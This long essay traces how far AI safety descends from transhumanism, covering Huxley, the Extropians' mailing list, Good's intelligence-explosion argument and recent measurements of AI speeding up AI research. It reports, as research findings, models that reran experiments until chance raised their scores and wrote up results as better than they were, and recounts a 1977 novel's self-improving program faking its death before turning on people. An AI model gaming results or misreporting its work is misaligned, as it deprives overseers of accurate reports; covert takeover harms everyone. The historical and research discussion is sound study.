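# Transhumanism and the origins of AI safety: how far one grew out of the other, and whether it matters now

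## What does it mean to say that AI safety grew out of transhumanism?

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome ageing, death, the limits of human intelligence and other biological constraints. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Some people have been prominent in both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which did much to make the danger of very capable machines a respectable subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on that danger, belonged to a transhumanist mailing list in the 1990s. Because of such links, some critics describe AI safety as an offshoot of transhumanism and think less of it for that. Whether they are right to call it an offshoot depends on what they mean by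 "AI safety" and by one thing growing out of another.

### Transhumanism before 1988

The Oxford English Dictionary added transhumanism in 2008, defining it as a belief that the human race can "evolve beyond its current limitations", especially through science and technology, according to IEET's *OED adds "transhumanism"* (2008). In *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (2025), the historian Ingrid Dunér describes a movement that also considers this change desirable. The desire matters to the definition because a person can expect radical enhancement and still dread it. Many transhumanists look forward to posthumans, beings descended from or made by humans and far more capable than any present human, but disagree about what posthumans would be. Some hope to move minds into silicon, as the scholarly website Critical Posthumanism notes, while others mean to stay biological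 and rewrite their genes.

Transhumanists tend to trace their history back a long way. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) begins with Gilgamesh and continues through Francis Bacon and Condorcet. Dunér is skeptical of such long histories. She argues that an Enlightenment philosopher could hope to reorganize society but could not think of humanity as an unfinished biological species, because that idea only became possible with Darwin. She looks for transhumanism's origins in Britain between the wars.

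In 1923, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane published *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*. According to Bostrom, Haldane predicted that genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter, and that gestation in artificial wombs would become common. The essay sold very well and prompted a series of replies and sequels. In one of them, *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the scientist J. D. Bernal speculated about space colonies and bionic implants. In *Transhumanism* (2022), the anthropologist Abou Farman also credits Bernal with the idea of the disembodied brain, which is closer to later talk of minds in machines than anything in Haldane.

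Neither man called himself a transhumanist. Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and the first head of UNESCO, attached the English word to these hopes. In a private note of 11 February 1951, which Dunér found, Huxley proposed "Transhumanism" as a name for the religion of the future. He had just come across "transhuman" in a play by T. S. Eliot. He used "Transhumanism" in a public lecture that April. Many writers mistakenly give the date as 1927. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016), a French study of the word, also corrects this error.

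The word reached a wider public through Huxley's five-page essay *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015). Huxley compares humanity to someone who wakes up as managing director of the business of evolution, without having applied for the post. The job is to find out what human beings are capable of and help them become it, with "man remaining man, but transcending himself". For this Huxley recommends better education, techniques of spiritual development, handsome towns and a policy to slow population growth. The essay never mentions computers or intelligent machines, although Huxley knew of early computers. Dunér records that a mechanical one he saw at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1933 impressed him enormously as a device for multiplying the power of brains. Any ideas that AI safety took from transhumanism therefore came from somewhere other than this essay. Huxley was also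 a committed eugenicist, which critics of the lineage use in their arguments.

Machines first appear in the writing of the next generation. In 1962 Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, published *The Prospect of Immortality*, which launched cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can repair and revive them. Hardly anyone signed up, and Bostrom reports that two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and their patients thawed. Farman nonetheless gives cryonics a large place in the story, because it brought together space enthusiasts, biologists, science-fiction readers and computer scientists. Ettinger also considered artificial minds, naming robots, along with dolphins and extraterrestrials, as intelligent creatures towards whom people might have to work out standards of conduct. His concern there seems to be more with how people should treat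 robots than with any danger from them. In *Man into Superman* (1972) he wrote of "transhumanity" and of storing personalities in electronic data banks.

The other populariser of these years was F. M. Esfandiary, an Iranian-American writer who taught at the New School in New York and renamed himself FM-2030 after the year he hoped to turn 100. He used "transhuman" to mean a transitional human, someone already on the way to becoming posthuman. The signs he listed included prostheses, frequent international travel, in vitro fertilisation and a lack of religious belief. Bostrom objects, fairly, that nobody explained why such traits would make someone closer to being posthuman. Through the 1970s and most of the 1980s, enthusiasts for life extension, cryonics, space and futurism mostly kept to separate groups. The Extropians, a mainly libertarian group active from 1988, began to bring them together.

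### The vocabulary of machine intelligence

Transhumanists who cared about computers were interested in superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. One way to reach it is to first build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. If such a machine could design better machines, and those could design even better ones, the result would be the intelligence explosion that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965 and the novelist Vernor Vinge later popularized as the singularity.

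Uploading, also known as whole brain emulation, would start from a human mind instead. As Bostrom describes it, technicians would scan a particular brain in enough detail to reconstruct its network of neurons, perhaps by imaging thin slices of it with powerful microscopes. They would combine that network with computational models of how each type of neuron behaves, then run the whole structure on a powerful computer. If the procedure worked, memory and personality would continue as software, in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would have survived.

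The vocabulary of AI safety is newer. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Under this definition, a reader who believes that humanity's potential is posthuman could count a comfortable civilisation that never changes as an existential catastrophe, though other readers would have no reason to.

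Two communities took up these worries early. The rationalists formed around Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, became a major source of people and money for the field. Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority now, which gives them a reason to care about anything that could cut the future short.

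### A wide and a narrow sense of "AI safety"

Researchers do not agree on where AI safety begins and ends. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish two answers. Under the wider one, which they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on biased algorithms, breaches of privacy, misinformation and human extinction, as well as technical work on keeping models reliable when given hostile inputs. It excludes research that is not naturally about reducing harm, such as a study of whether an algorithm has any legitimate authority over the people it judges.

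The narrow answer, the Catastrophic Conception, is that the field deals exclusively or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that this sense is as old as the phrase "AI safety". They find it in the self-descriptions of research forums and institutes, in outsiders' surveys of the field, and even in Wikipedia's article, which opens with the wide definition but adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. They explain the confusion by distinguishing the concept people think they are using from the one that governs what they do. Many researchers would accept the wide definition if asked, but still treat work on bias as outside their field.

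Other work presents AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of identifying hazards in an engineered system, estimating how likely each one is and reducing the total risk. Whatever AI safety has taken from that discipline does not trace back to Haldane or Ettinger.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the wide sense because it explains what the various research programmes have in common and lets people judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. They are recommending what the phrase ought to mean, which leaves the history open, but the choice of sense does much to decide the historical question. In the wide sense, most AI safety plainly did not come from transhumanism. Nobody needs a view about posthumans to object to a biased face-recognition system, and Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on that problem, also helped coin TESCREAL, a hostile acronym for transhumanism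 and six neighbouring outlooks. In the narrow sense, the claim that AI safety grew out of transhumanism deserves to be taken seriously. A defender can therefore defeat the claim by defining the field so widely that transhumanists are a small part of it, and a critic can secure it by counting only the circle that knew them. People who assert the lineage nearly always mean the narrow field, so the claim should be tested against that field.

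### Four claims and five kinds of descent

Four things are said to descend from transhumanism: AI safety, the idea of a singularity, AI research itself, and the companies now trying to build AGI. Writers often fail to separate these claims. Critical Posthumanism, for instance, presents transhumanism as the outlook underlying all the philosophies that inform the dream of building AGI. Yet any one of the four claims could be true while the rest were false. A founder might get the ambition to build AGI from transhumanist books, then hire researchers whose methods came from statisticians and psychologists with no interest in transhumanism. Safety researchers might have gotten their fears from transhumanists even if AI research, which held its founding workshop in 1956, developed independently of them.

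The phrase "grew out of" is just as vague. Dunér places the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the safety organisation that Yudkowsky helped to found, among bodies "in close proximity" to transhumanist ideas. The description is fair enough, but proximity could mean several things, each of which would leave different evidence: that the institute's staff had read transhumanist books, belonged to transhumanist groups, taken money from transhumanists or wanted the future that transhumanists want.

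| What may have passed down | What would show it | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Citations, reading lists, letters, acknowledgements | Two authors who say similar things |
| People | The same names in transhumanist groups and later on the staff of safety organisations | A chance acquaintance |
| Institutions | Founding documents, changes of name, one body set up as successor to another | A shared city or shared interests |
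| Money | Grant records, with the donor's stated reasons | A donor's private enthusiasms |
| Aims | Mission statements, and the reasons researchers give for their work | Agreement on a forecast |

Ideas are the hardest to trace, as the dispute over Huxley's influence shows. Max More, the philosopher who co-founded the Extropians' magazine, says that he coined "transhumanism" in its modern sense independently in 1990, and the artist Natasha Vita-More, his wife and fellow transhumanist, has dismissed the supposed link to Huxley as a misconception. Dunér found documents that suggest otherwise. In 1991 More's magazine printed a glossary that credited Huxley with the word "transhuman", but by 1993 the credit was gone. FM-2030's papers contain reading lists that include a 1965 book on cyborgs by D. S. Halacy, who took the term "transhuman" from Huxley. This is good evidence because each link is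 documented. Dunér also points out that Huxley called the evolution of mind "anti-entropic" decades before More made "extropy" his watchword. This evidence is much weaker, because both men could have started from the same physics, and she herself warns that similarity need not mean any connection. Even a documented link doesn't prove that the earlier author was indispensable, and Dunér allows that the wider trends might have run the same course if Huxley had never coined the word.

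Shared members are easier to find, but they are also easier to misread as evidence of influence. Critical Posthumanism lists Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson among those whom the Extropians' mailing list brought together. But Bostrom describes the list as a hangout for some people who enjoyed futuristic talk and "were not necessarily joiners". A subscriber may have first met the idea of superintelligence there, or may have met it earlier, in Good's article or in science fiction, and subscribed to find others who took it seriously. Influence can also run the other way. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, frequented the L5 group, a circle of space enthusiasts formed in Arizona in 1975 that drew in many later transhumanists. By then he had been working on thinking machines for some twenty years, so if an idea passed between him and the futurists, it is at least as likely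 to have come from him.

To show that a safety researcher inherited an idea from transhumanists, a historian needs to know when the idea appeared as well as who belonged to both groups. The idea should appear in a transhumanist text or discussion, be absent from what the researcher wrote before then, and appear in what the researcher wrote afterwards, preferably with an acknowledgment. Ideas can also spread between groups that share no members. A student who reads *Superintelligence* today learns arguments worked out by a transhumanist and may never meet another one. That student need not adopt transhumanist aims along with the arguments, and may conclude from the prospect of machines that outthink people that people should stay in charge and stay much as they are.

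## Where did the idea of a singularity come from?

The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and the future becomes hard to foresee. The central argument for it was in print by 1965, and pieces of that argument go back to the nineteenth century. The people who put it together were mostly mathematicians, and none of those who wrote before 1988 seems to have belonged to a transhumanist group. The singularity looks like a transhumanist idea because the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) did much to popularize the term, is a transhumanist who expects people to merge with their machines and has signed up for cryonics.

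### From Butler to von Neumann

In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared, Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a local newspaper. Butler suggested that machines were evolving too, much faster than animals, and would one day replace people as the dominant creatures on Earth. He proposed destroying them before that happened, though he was a satirist and it is hard to know how seriously he meant it. In his account people make all the improvements, much as breeders improve horses, so the process can't speed itself up.

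Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up Butler's conclusion. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Muehlhauser's timeline of early writing on dangerous AI, quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He also mentioned Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose characters destroy their machines for fear of such a takeover. Julian Huxley first used the word "transhumanism" in public that same year, but there is no evidence that Turing knew of it.

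John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the first modern computers, came near the idea twice, but apparently never connected the two thoughts. In a 1948 lecture he observed that a machine which builds another machine normally has to be more complicated than its product. He thought that above a certain threshold of complexity, machines might be able to build machines more complicated than themselves, as living things have done over the course of evolution. In 1958, a year after von Neumann's death, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Vernor Vinge, who quoted Ulam's recollection in *The coming technological singularity*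 (1993), thought that von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, rather than superhuman intellect.

Butler, Turing and von Neumann had all died before Robert Ettinger's 1962 book on cryonics gave people with transhumanist hopes something to organise around. Ulam lived until 1984 but has no evident place in that history either. By the 1960s the worry had also reached the business press. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), published in *Fortune*, listed three main fears about computers, including that they would become so intelligent and creative as to leave most people humiliatingly inferior.

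### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design an even better one. An "explosion" would then occur, and people would no longer need to work. He said this could end in "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Giving machines that aim is close to what researchers now call alignment, and Good wrote about it three years before Ettinger's book.

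The version that everyone quotes comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which appeared in 1965. Much of that paper concerns how networks of neurons might produce thought. The argument about machines takes up a few sentences, which break down as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
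2. People can build such a machine. Good thought it more likely than not that they would do so before the end of the twentieth century.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
5. Those machines could design better ones in turn, so there would be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.
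6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The fourth step has a gap, because a machine that can design better machines than any human can might still be unable to design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers closes this gap in *The Singularity* (2010) by assuming that people designed the ultraintelligent machine. It is then no better than the best machine people can design, and since it can improve on that, it can improve on itself. This argument covers only one round of improvement. For the fifth step to follow, each gain in intelligence has to bring enough extra design skill to produce the next gain, without taking longer every time. Good's definition does not guarantee this, and most of the later dispute is about whether it is true.

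People who quote the passage usually leave out the condition in the sixth step, according to an article in Gizmodo, along with the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. So Good was both eager for the machine and worried about it. His condition is odd because he expected the machine to explain how to control it, so it would have to be docile before anyone knew how to keep it docile. Good (1970) proposed founding an association to deal with the dangers. The only transhumanist organizations he could have joined in 1965 were the first small cryonics societies, and there is no sign that he did.

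### Three meanings of one word

Vinge was the one who called Good's explosion a singularity, first in a magazine column in 1983 and then in the 1993 essay, which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that within thirty years people would be able to create superhuman intelligence, and that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended". He drew explicitly on Good, quoting his argument at length. He thought superhuman intelligence could come from computers, but also from biological enhancement or closer links between brains and machines, which were transhumanist projects too. The Extropians read him avidly, though he seems to have been an author they admired rather than a member. Robin Hanson later gathered comments on his idea from transhumanists and others.

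After Vinge, writers used the word for at least three different things, which Yudkowsky himself later separated in much the same way.

One version of the idea is based on accelerating change. Kurzweil holds that computing and many other technologies improve exponentially, and regularly enough that he could predict a singularity in 2045. In this view, the overall trend matters more than any particular machine, and no machine has to redesign itself for the singularity to happen.

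Another version of the idea is an event horizon for prediction, named after the boundary around a black hole that outside observers cannot see past. People cannot foresee what minds much smarter than theirs will do, so forecasts stop at the point where such minds appear. Vinge stressed this, and so did the young Yudkowsky. In *Sites* (1996), a post to the Extropian mailing list, Yudkowsky announced an essay as an attempt to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human".

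The third meaning is Good's intelligence explosion. Someone can accept any of the three and reject the others. Kurzweil describes life after 2045 in some detail, which he could not do if there were a horizon. A horizon could arrive without an explosion if people slowly built one superhuman machine that never improved itself. And an explosion might stop while people could still understand what was happening. The explosion matters most here because safety researchers who argue from recursive self-improvement rely on it. It is also the meaning with a proper argument behind it.

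### The arithmetic of a speed explosion

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a mathematician who had attended AI's founding workshop in 1956, described a different route to the same outcome. If computer speed doubles at regular intervals, and machines as capable as people then take over designing computers, each faster generation of computers will design the next one sooner. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. Unlike Good's machines, these designers do not have to become more intelligent. Solomonoff was an AI researcher with no evident transhumanist connections at the time.

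Yudkowsky was seventeen when he gave the argument its best-known form, in "Staring into the Singularity", the essay he announced to the Extropians. A blog post, *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduces the opening lines. Each doubling of speed takes two years of work, as the workers experience time. While people do the work, those are two ordinary years. Once machines that think at human speed take over, the first doubling also takes two years. Now the machines run twice as fast, so they get through the next two years of work in one calendar year, the next in six months, the next in three. The total is

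2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After ten doublings, the machines run 1,024 times as fast, and just under four years have passed. An infinite number of doublings would take four years. Using estimates for the human brain and the computers of the day, Yudkowsky calculated that the singularity would come in 2021. He wanted it to come sooner, though he later changed his mind about hurrying.

No physical machine can become infinitely fast, so the sum must leave something out. It assumes, for example, that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling instead takes r times as much work as the one before, each calendar interval is r/2 times as long as the previous one. When r is less than 2, the intervals add up to 4/(2 − r) years.

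| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Calendar years between doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same (r = 1) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | Limit after 4 years |
| Half as much again (r = 1.5) | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 … | Limit after 8 years |
| Twice as much (r = 2) | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Steady doubling, no limit |
| Three times as much (r = 3) | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 … | Doublings come more and more slowly |

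Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough that the work required for further progress grows as fast as the workers' speed.

The sum also assumes that only thinking takes time. Suppose that a tenth of the first two-year cycle, about ten weeks, goes on building a factory or waiting for an experiment, and that every later cycle needs the same ten weeks however fast the thinking becomes. The intervals are then 2, 1.1, 0.65 and 0.43 years, and they level off at ten weeks, so speed never becomes infinite and there is no singularity in the mathematical sense. But computers would still be doubling in speed about five times a year, a thirtyfold annual improvement, which is fast enough to worry about.

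### Chalmers's version and Thorstad's objections

Chalmers's version of Good's argument is much more cautious about time. He argues that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, AI above human level within decades after that, and AI far above human level within further decades. Each claim holds only if nothing gets in the way, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. He expects that brain emulation or artificial evolution could produce human-level AI, and that people could then extend whatever method had worked. He bases the last stage on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

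The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks that there is almost no evidence for this thesis. Chalmers's evidence is that Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both objections seem right to me as criticisms of the example, but they leave open whether the thesis is true.

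Thorstad's own argument is about growth rates. An explosion requires rapid growth that lasts, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Growth often looks explosive for a while and then levels off. A well-known 1960 model, fitted to past growth, predicted that world population would reach infinity in 2026. He also expects good ideas to become harder to find, like fish in a heavily fished pond. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, American regulators approved over forty drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort about eighteenfold.

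That last figure is less damaging than it sounds. Forty-three years is about twenty-one doublings, so an eighteenfold rise over that period means each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more work than the last. With r at 1.14, the times in Yudkowsky's model still add up to a finite total, a little under five years. Thorstad rightly warns that even a small rate of diminishing returns becomes very large when it compounds, but in this model the researchers' speed also compounds, and much faster.

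His points about bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer. If a process has ten equal parts and nine of them become instantaneous, the whole still runs only ten times faster. Chip plants cost billions and take years to build, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Yudkowsky himself makes a related point in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he argues that giving chip engineers faster computers would barely change Moore's law, because the engineers would think no faster than before. Each gain in computer speed would accelerate the next only if the machines did the research.

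Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, uses chess to make the same case against Good: computers' ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. However, this comparison depends heavily on how the rating scale works. A player rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

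Thorstad invited defenders to find a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. One candidate comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast but getting harder to measure, so the exact shape of the curve may be hard to establish. The tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can do a job twice as long isn't obviously twice as intelligent. But the measure is close to what matters for an intelligence explosion, which is how much AI research a machine can do.

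Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a more general model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. If effort rises in step with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls as intelligence rises, intelligence grows faster and reaches infinity in a finite time, eighteen months in Bostrom's example. To justify falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposed that capacity had doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad rightly objects that effort had not been constant and that capacity is not intelligence.

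This defeats at least Bostrom's evidence for an eighteen-month explosion, but it is a much weaker objection to Chalmers's argument. By Thorstad's own arithmetic, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, well within the decades that Chalmers allows. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky says the key issue is the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more a mind improves when it uses its abilities to improve itself. Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, think both sides have been relying on weaker data than they realise, and recommend experiments.

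### What AI now does for AI research

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI development. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. As Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance.

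The doubling is uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders have to take much of the analysis on trust. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone would support the view that there was one jump in otherwise steady progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and that full self-improvement may be less than a year away.

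An acceleration does not by itself show that machines are improving machines. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The 80 per cent figure therefore matters more to Good's argument than the doubling does, but it is less certain. Still, the situation has changed quickly. METR's randomised trial, described in its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had sped them up.

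*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can do the inventing without people. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, were asked to find a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, seemingly by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short, so the difficulty lay in carrying out a known idea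 as well as in having a new one. Owen and Bye add that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

These findings are compatible. METR measured a company in which people and AI work together, and Epoch AI measured AI on its own. A company could double its pace if AI did half the work almost instantly and the other half still went at human speed. To work ten times as fast, it would need AI to do at least nine-tenths of the work, probably including the inventing that Sol and Fable 5 did badly. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Thorstad could fairly answer that METR's result is again one point on a curve. Knowing r, the rate at which each improvement becomes harder than the last, would settle the matter, but a single year's speed-up isn't enough to determine it.

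### How much came before the transhumanists

Everything needed for the explosion argument was in print by 1985, three years before the Extropians began. Good had also stated the danger and the need for control, and novelists had described other dangers. Muehlhauser's timeline includes a 1977 novel, *The Adolescence of P-1*, in which a self-improving program fakes its own death and gathers strength in secret before it turns on people. Muehlhauser was running Yudkowsky's institute when he compiled the list and had some reason to want respectable predecessors for its ideas, but the dates are easy to check. Judging by who published first, transhumanists did not originate the idea.

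Transhumanists did keep Good's argument in circulation. According to Chalmers, Good's article was little appreciated when it appeared, and most of the later discussion took place outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops. Chalmers first gave his own paper as a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute organised. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, the historian Apolline Taillandier (2021) treats artificial superintelligence as one of three great transhumanist projects, alongside cryonics and nanotechnology, and finds in all of them the hope of a better, posthuman stage of history. None of the six steps in Good's argument depends on that hope. Safety researchers who rely on the argument are using the work of a wartime codebreaker, though they may well have first heard of him from a transhumanist.

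## What did the transhumanists of the 1990s add?

Many of the transhumanists who kept Good's argument in circulation were Extropians, a small group that argued about how fast an intelligence explosion would go, in terms that people still use. They also tied the explosion to uploading and molecular manufacturing, neither of which has arrived. Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, traces rationalism, effective altruism, cryptocurrencies and modern thinking about AI to the Extropians' mailing list. For AI that goes too far, since Good had written about both the explosion and the need for control decades earlier.

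### The magazine and the mailing list

Max More was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics firm, according to The Observer (1995). He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity and met Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow and later became a law professor. In the autumn of 1988 they printed fifty copies of the first issue of *Extropy*, according to *The Subculture*, a chapter on the movement's early years. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined extropy as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". Extropians wanted to increase it.

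Earlier versions of the principles also included "spontaneous order", a term the economist Friedrich Hayek used for order that arises without a planner, as in a market. Most Extropians distrusted governments and preferred to protect people with technology, such as untraceable electronic cash. People with these politics were unlikely to ask the state to supervise AI, as many safety researchers now do. By 1998 More had replaced "spontaneous order" with the milder "open society".

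The mailing list opened in 1991 and the first conference followed in 1994. *The Extropian Creed*, a critical portrait by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, reports that the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. Goertzel names Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil among the well-known figures behind the movement. Such lists need checking, since *The Subculture* counts the physicist Richard Feynman among the magazine's subscribers, although he died in February 1988, months before the magazine began.

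The evidence is better for most of the people who matter to AI safety. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine's seventeen issues, lists two articles each by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Hal Finney, a programmer who later received the first bitcoin payment. A single 1993 issue, whose contents are listed by Neural Archive, included Moravec's "Pigs in cyberspace" and a piece by Finney on electronic cash. Robin Hanson wrote for the magazine in 1994. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, reviewed a book for the final issue, according to More's September 1996 message to the list, *Extropy #17 on ExI web site*. Hanson, Finney and Yudkowsky often posted to the list, and Bostrom contributed to at least one long debate there, about Vinge.

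The evidence for other names is weaker. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes Wei Dai, a cryptographer who later worked on decision theory, as an original participant, and Dai later put a copy of the archive online. Eric Drexler, the main theorist of molecular manufacturing, gave forecasts alongside other Extropians in 1995, but in the debate about Vinge the others refer to him as someone who isn't taking part. Minsky took part in a summit that the Extropy Institute organised years later, but that is little evidence that he was a founder.

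The list's public archive starts in 1996, and the earlier posts remain private. Members originally paid to join and agreed not to copy posts to outsiders. An idea that first appears in the public archive may be five years older, and outsiders can't tell who proposed it. In June 1999 Yudkowsky heard that nobody had kept the first five years and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria, but More told him to relax, because the list did have an archive. Even public material survived partly by luck. *Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996) compared several routes to superhuman intelligence. Clemmensen lost the paper, and it survives because the novelist Damien Broderick had saved a copy.

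### Arguments about speed

Some Extropians wanted to reach the singularity as soon as possible. In *Interim purpose*, Yudkowsky (1996) passed on an objection from Tim Freeman, a reader who still wanted the singularity but did not accept that speed should be the goal. The following year, in a thread called *The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, Finney observed that the singularity always seemed to be twenty or thirty years away, and asked for evidence that anyone in 1980 had expected it in 2035. Yudkowsky replied from memory that Moravec had calculated around 1980 that machines would match people in 2035. Finney pointed to a Vinge story from 1966 that predicted intelligence enhancement in 1984, only eighteen years ahead.

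The fullest debate came in September 1998, when Hanson asked the list to concentrate on what Vinge had claimed. He kept fifteen of the messages on his website as *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). Hanson asked whether faster processors produce faster progress. He pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years, although human brains ran no faster. He also noted that economic growth had hardly changed over the previous century, even though computers had become vastly faster.

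Finney suggested that computers might not yet do enough thinking to matter. Within a few decades their total power would exceed that of all human brains, and the ability to solve problems might then grow with it. Hanson answered that even this would give a doubling time of perhaps two years, which might be too slow for Vinge's scenario. It would still be astonishing, since the world economy now takes more than twenty years to double.

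Hanson also disputed the doubling argument made in "Staring into the Singularity". He argued that if more researchers meant proportionately faster doublings, computer hardware should have improved faster as the industry hired more people. He didn't think it had, and asked whether anyone had figures. Thorstad estimates that the chip industry increased its research effort eighteenfold just to keep Moore's law going, which supports Hanson on this point.

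Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen, conceded that the doubling argument was an illustration and not a plausible scenario. His real argument was that once technology can improve intelligence, the speed of progress depends on how much progress has already happened. He thought this feedback would push change to extremes. He believed he could produce a machine with superhuman scientific ability within five years, given a computer as powerful as a brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. He relied on Drexler for the speed of the hardware, and admitted that he had only an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology.

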